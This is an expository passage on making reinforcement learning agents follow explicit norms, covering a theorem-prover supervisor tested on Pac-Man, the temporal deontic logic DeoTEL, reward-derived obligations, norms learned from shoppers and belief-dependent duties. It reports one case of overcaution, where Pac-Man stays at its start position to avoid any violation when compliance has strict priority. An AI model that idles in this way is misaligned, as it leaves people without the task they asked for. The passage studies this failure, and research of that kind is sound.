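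Scheutz and Little argue that agents with explicit norms can justify their actions by citing those norms, even when the norms conflict, whereas agents that learn only from rewards can represent choices but not conflicts. They seem right about what an agent can cite, but a norm is the agent's actual reason only if it influenced what the agent did.

### A theorem prover as supervisor

In the supervisor that *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses, explicit norms do influence the agent's choices. It works as follows:

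1. A labelling function turns the current state into facts, such as where the ghosts are.
2. The supervisor adds the norms, written in defeasible deontic logic, and strict rules by which the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are forbidden.
4. The supervisor either removes the forbidden actions from the agent's options or, during training, penalises the agent for choosing one.

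If every action is forbidden, the filter scores each action by how much of the normative system it violates and allows only those that violate the least.

In the main test, Pac-Man has a duty to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. No rule says that Pac-Man must not eat the ghost, so the prover has to derive this. These are the results over 1,000 games in a small maze with one ghost:

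| Use of the supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalties in training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone ruins Pac-Man's play because it acts too late. The paper compares this to a driver who discovers a road is private only on reaching it and has to turn back. Training with penalties teaches the agent to choose another route from the start, and the filter catches most of the remaining violations.

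The filter has an advantage when the rules change. In a larger maze with two ghosts, Neufeld added permission to eat the blue one. With the filter, an agent trained without norms ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. An agent trained with penalties under the new rules still avoided both ghosts, because its inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colour. After Neufeld gave it a separate input for each ghost, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

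In the larger maze, Pac-Man also behaved like the car that never leaves the garage. When compliance had strict priority over the game, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not violate any norms.

The supervisor has to call the prover at every step, and even with an obligation operator it still handles some norms incorrectly. Suppose the agent can take only one of the actions a, b and c. It must do a, and if it does not do a, it must do b. The duty to do a then forbids both b and c. This prohibition follows from strict rules, so it defeats the duty to do b. As a result, the agent receives the same penalty for b as for c, although it should do b if it fails to do a.

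### DeoTEL and its repeaters

The supervisor considers one state at a time, so duties with deadlines need something more. DeoTEL, the logic that Soldà and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines temporal operators with O and with the defeasible rules of answer set programming. It represents a lasting norm with a repeater, a special atom that carries the norm from one state to the next. Two axioms govern it:

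- **Derivation:** whenever the repeater is true, so is its content.
- **Propagation:** if the repeater is true, none of its stopping conditions holds, and nothing cancels it in the next state, then it is true in the next state.

For the office agent's duty to keep a log, the content is O(k) and the stopping condition is d, the end of the day. For the duty to notify the data officer, the content is (d ∨ n) → O(n), and the repeater stops at d or n. If the agent sends a record without authorisation and never gives notice, the result is:

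| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | s | none | none | d |
| Repeater | true | true | true | true |
| Is O(n) derived? | no | no | no | yes, and the agent violates it |

If the agent gives notice at position 3 instead, O(n) appears there, already fulfilled, and the repeater stops. So O(n) appears once for this duty, either fulfilled or violated, which makes duties easy to count. Soldà and colleagues point out that counting fails if O applies directly to a temporal formula. An obligation to pay by January would then entail obligations to pay by February, by March, and so on, and a single payment would fulfil them all.

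However, O(n) is absent at positions 2 and 3, when the agent most needs to know about its duty, so a program has to check the repeater instead. The repeater does the same job as the automaton's state "notice due". DeoTEL also counts a notice given in the state where the day ends as on time, whereas the usual violation formula counts it as late.

Repeaters make it easy to cancel a duty. If the company decides that test records do not require a notice, it can add one rule that cancels the repeater when a transfer turns out to be a test. In LTL, it would have to rewrite the violation formula.

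In the main example, people who test positive for a disease must stay in quarantine until they test negative. If they are in quarantine when they test positive, they must also report being in quarantine before they test negative. While they are violating quarantine, they must not report being in it. Someone who leaves quarantine and still has not reported when they test negative is both obliged and forbidden to report. DeoTEL allows this if the facts determine whether the person reports, because the person has then violated one of the two norms. The same provision prevents a contradiction in the gentle murder paradox, but the resulting model still contains a duty to kill.

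### Why LTL can encode DeoTEL

Deciding whether a DeoTEL theory has a model can take exponential memory. The problem is much easier for a restricted fragment, whose theories Soldà and colleagues translate into LTL formulas of polynomial size. This fragment covers planning problems in which an action may require permission or a goal may be to fulfil a duty.

In the translation, each obligation becomes an ordinary atom. The rule against reporting becomes, in simplified form, G(f ↔ (o ∧ ¬q)), where f stands for "reporting is forbidden", o for "quarantine is obligatory" and q for "the person is in quarantine".

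The theorem that no LTL formula behaves as an obligation concerns formulas that are true exactly when someone complies. The translation does not contradict it, because the atom o stays true when the person walks out of quarantine. Like other atoms for norms, o and f get their deontic meaning from outside LTL, here from DeoTEL's rules. If another rule also forbids reporting, f is no longer equivalent to o ∧ ¬q, so the translation has to change.

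The translation also needs few atoms. The office agent's four statements would need 65,536 obligation atoms in standard deontic logic, but only 16 deontic atoms in DeoTEL, four for each statement: "obligatory", "explicitly not obligatory", "forbidden" and "explicitly permitted". This is enough because O(p ∨ q) is equivalent to O(p) ∨ O(q) in DeoTEL, and the other connectives behave similarly. As a result, DeoTEL cannot express a duty that leaves the agent a choice, such as notifying either the data officer or a manager. Soldà and colleagues had not yet implemented the logic, but they planned to use an existing solver.

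### Obligations derived from rewards

Deontic logics of agency can derive obligations from rewards instead of written norms. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) defines a strategic obligation as whatever every optimal policy guarantees. Their program computes an optimal policy, removes all actions outside that policy, and uses a model checker to test whether the required condition holds. For a model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, the reported checks took 21 to 25 seconds per obligation.

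In one example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. Its reward favours the shortest route, and the optimal policy almost never avoids a children's playground. The designers require the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the reward unchanged and adjust the policy to raise this probability whenever it is too low, and to raise the expected reward otherwise. The drone meets the requirement, and its expected reward falls from 142 to almost 120.

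By their definition, however, the original drone had no obligation to avoid the playground, because its optimal policy did not avoid it. The adjusted drone has no such obligation either, since its reward is the same. The check tests whether the reward fits a norm the designers already had in mind. The definition also creates accidental duties, such as a duty to fly over a car park that happens to lie on every optimal route.

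In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) distinguish the reward for an agent's mission from a second, unwritten reward that would make its norms optimal. To write down the second reward, someone would need a criterion for valuing courses of events, and that criterion would itself need a logical formulation, which they acknowledge is circular. Their algorithm avoids the second reward by allowing only actions that keep the probability of meeting the norm high enough. It guarantees only that no single permitted change would improve the final policy. In a test with six states, the algorithm with added random exploration found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

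These logics handle contrary-to-duty obligations naturally, because an agent's obligations depend on where it is. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change the reward so that the drone ought to head for a checkpoint, force it off course, and confirm that it then ought to return to the start.

### Obligations learned from shoppers

Scheutz and Little have an agent learn its obligations by watching others. If the agent has seen only one action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats each of them as permitted. It treats everything else as forbidden.

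An experiment tested this in a simulated supermarket, with 1,000 demonstrations of walking to the shopping baskets. Of the 349 relevant positions, 278 received an obligatory action, so the agent had little left to learn. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training and violated no norms. An ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 episodes to become reliable. Another method, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, took about 50 hours and recovered the reward for reaching the baskets but no norms.

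Most of the 278 "obligations" are not norms in the usual sense. For example, no supermarket requires customers to turn left at a particular floor tile. Scheutz and Little concede that an observed action may be the best one without being obligatory. Their method for finding more general obligations has the same problem. From two complete shopping trips, it produced obligations to take a basket, put something in it, pay and leave, but someone who looks around and buys nothing has done nothing wrong. Still, a person can read "it is obligatory to put something in the basket" and delete it, which is much harder to do with a mistake in a neural network.

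The method also assumes that the demonstrators follow the norms and that every action has a predictable result. In the basket experiment, the demonstrator was a reinforcement learner trained with a 50-point penalty for every violation that monitors detected, so the explicit obligations came indirectly from violation conditions.

### Duties that depend on beliefs

A self-driving car must move to the right if an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, but must not do so if there is a cyclist on its right. Suppose the car knows that the emergency vehicle is coming but not whether there is a cyclist. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) uses this example to study norms that depend on beliefs ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). Its logic distinguishes a ban that applies if the car believes there is a cyclist from one that applies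 if the car cannot rule a cyclist out. Only the second ban applies to this car.

Let c mean that there is a cyclist on the car's right and r that the car moves right. The violation formula F(c ∧ r) counts a breach even if the car had every reason to think its right side was clear. It also misses a car that moves right without checking when no cyclist is there. Replacing c with a label u for "the car cannot rule out a cyclist" fixes both errors, so this rule needs only an extra label.

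Explicit obligation operators can also represent an agent's beliefs about the norms themselves. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, moving right can be forbidden without the car believing so, for example because nobody has told it about the rule. A violation formula is true whether the car ignored the rule or never received it, but the car needs retraining in the first case and an updated rulebook in the second.

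The logic also covers decisions under uncertainty. Suppose failing to make way has a weight of 1 and moving towards a cyclist has a weight of 2. In the worst case, moving right has a total violation weight of 2 and staying put has a total of 1, so the car should stay put given what it believes. If there is no cyclist, moving right would have been better. The best action given the agent's beliefs always matches the best action given the facts if the norms' conditions refer only to the agent's own beliefs, those beliefs determine which norms exist and what they require, and the beliefs are correct. Finding the best decision is then a standard optimisation problem with efficient solvers, but Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented this. Their logic has no temporal operators, so it cannot express deadlines.

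### Dividing the work

Engesser and Ciabattoni also define violation for explicit norms. An agent violates O(p|q) when O(p|q) ∧ q ∧ ¬p is true, meaning that the norm exists, its condition holds and the agent does not do what it requires. If the rulebook is fixed, O(p|q) is always true and a program can leave it out. That leaves q ∧ ¬p, the condition inside the ordinary violation formula F(q ∧ ¬p).

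This suggests writing the norms explicitly in a rulebook and deriving the violation formulas from it. A prover works out exceptions, definitions and permissions, and a program compiles the results into automata. The automata are fast enough to monitor every step and can supply penalties for training. When an automaton detects a breach, the prover can use the same facts to find the rule to cite.

Changes to the rulebook take effect at different speeds. A filter that consults the prover applies a new rule immediately, while an automaton applies it after someone recompiles the formulas. A trained policy may need further training. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* reduces this problem by adding a label for each norm to the agent's input, which an operator can set to "on", "off" or "let the judge decide". This lets the operator suspend a norm after training, but not add one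 that the agent has never encountered. The agent may cite a new rule correctly but still break it until someone retrains the agent.
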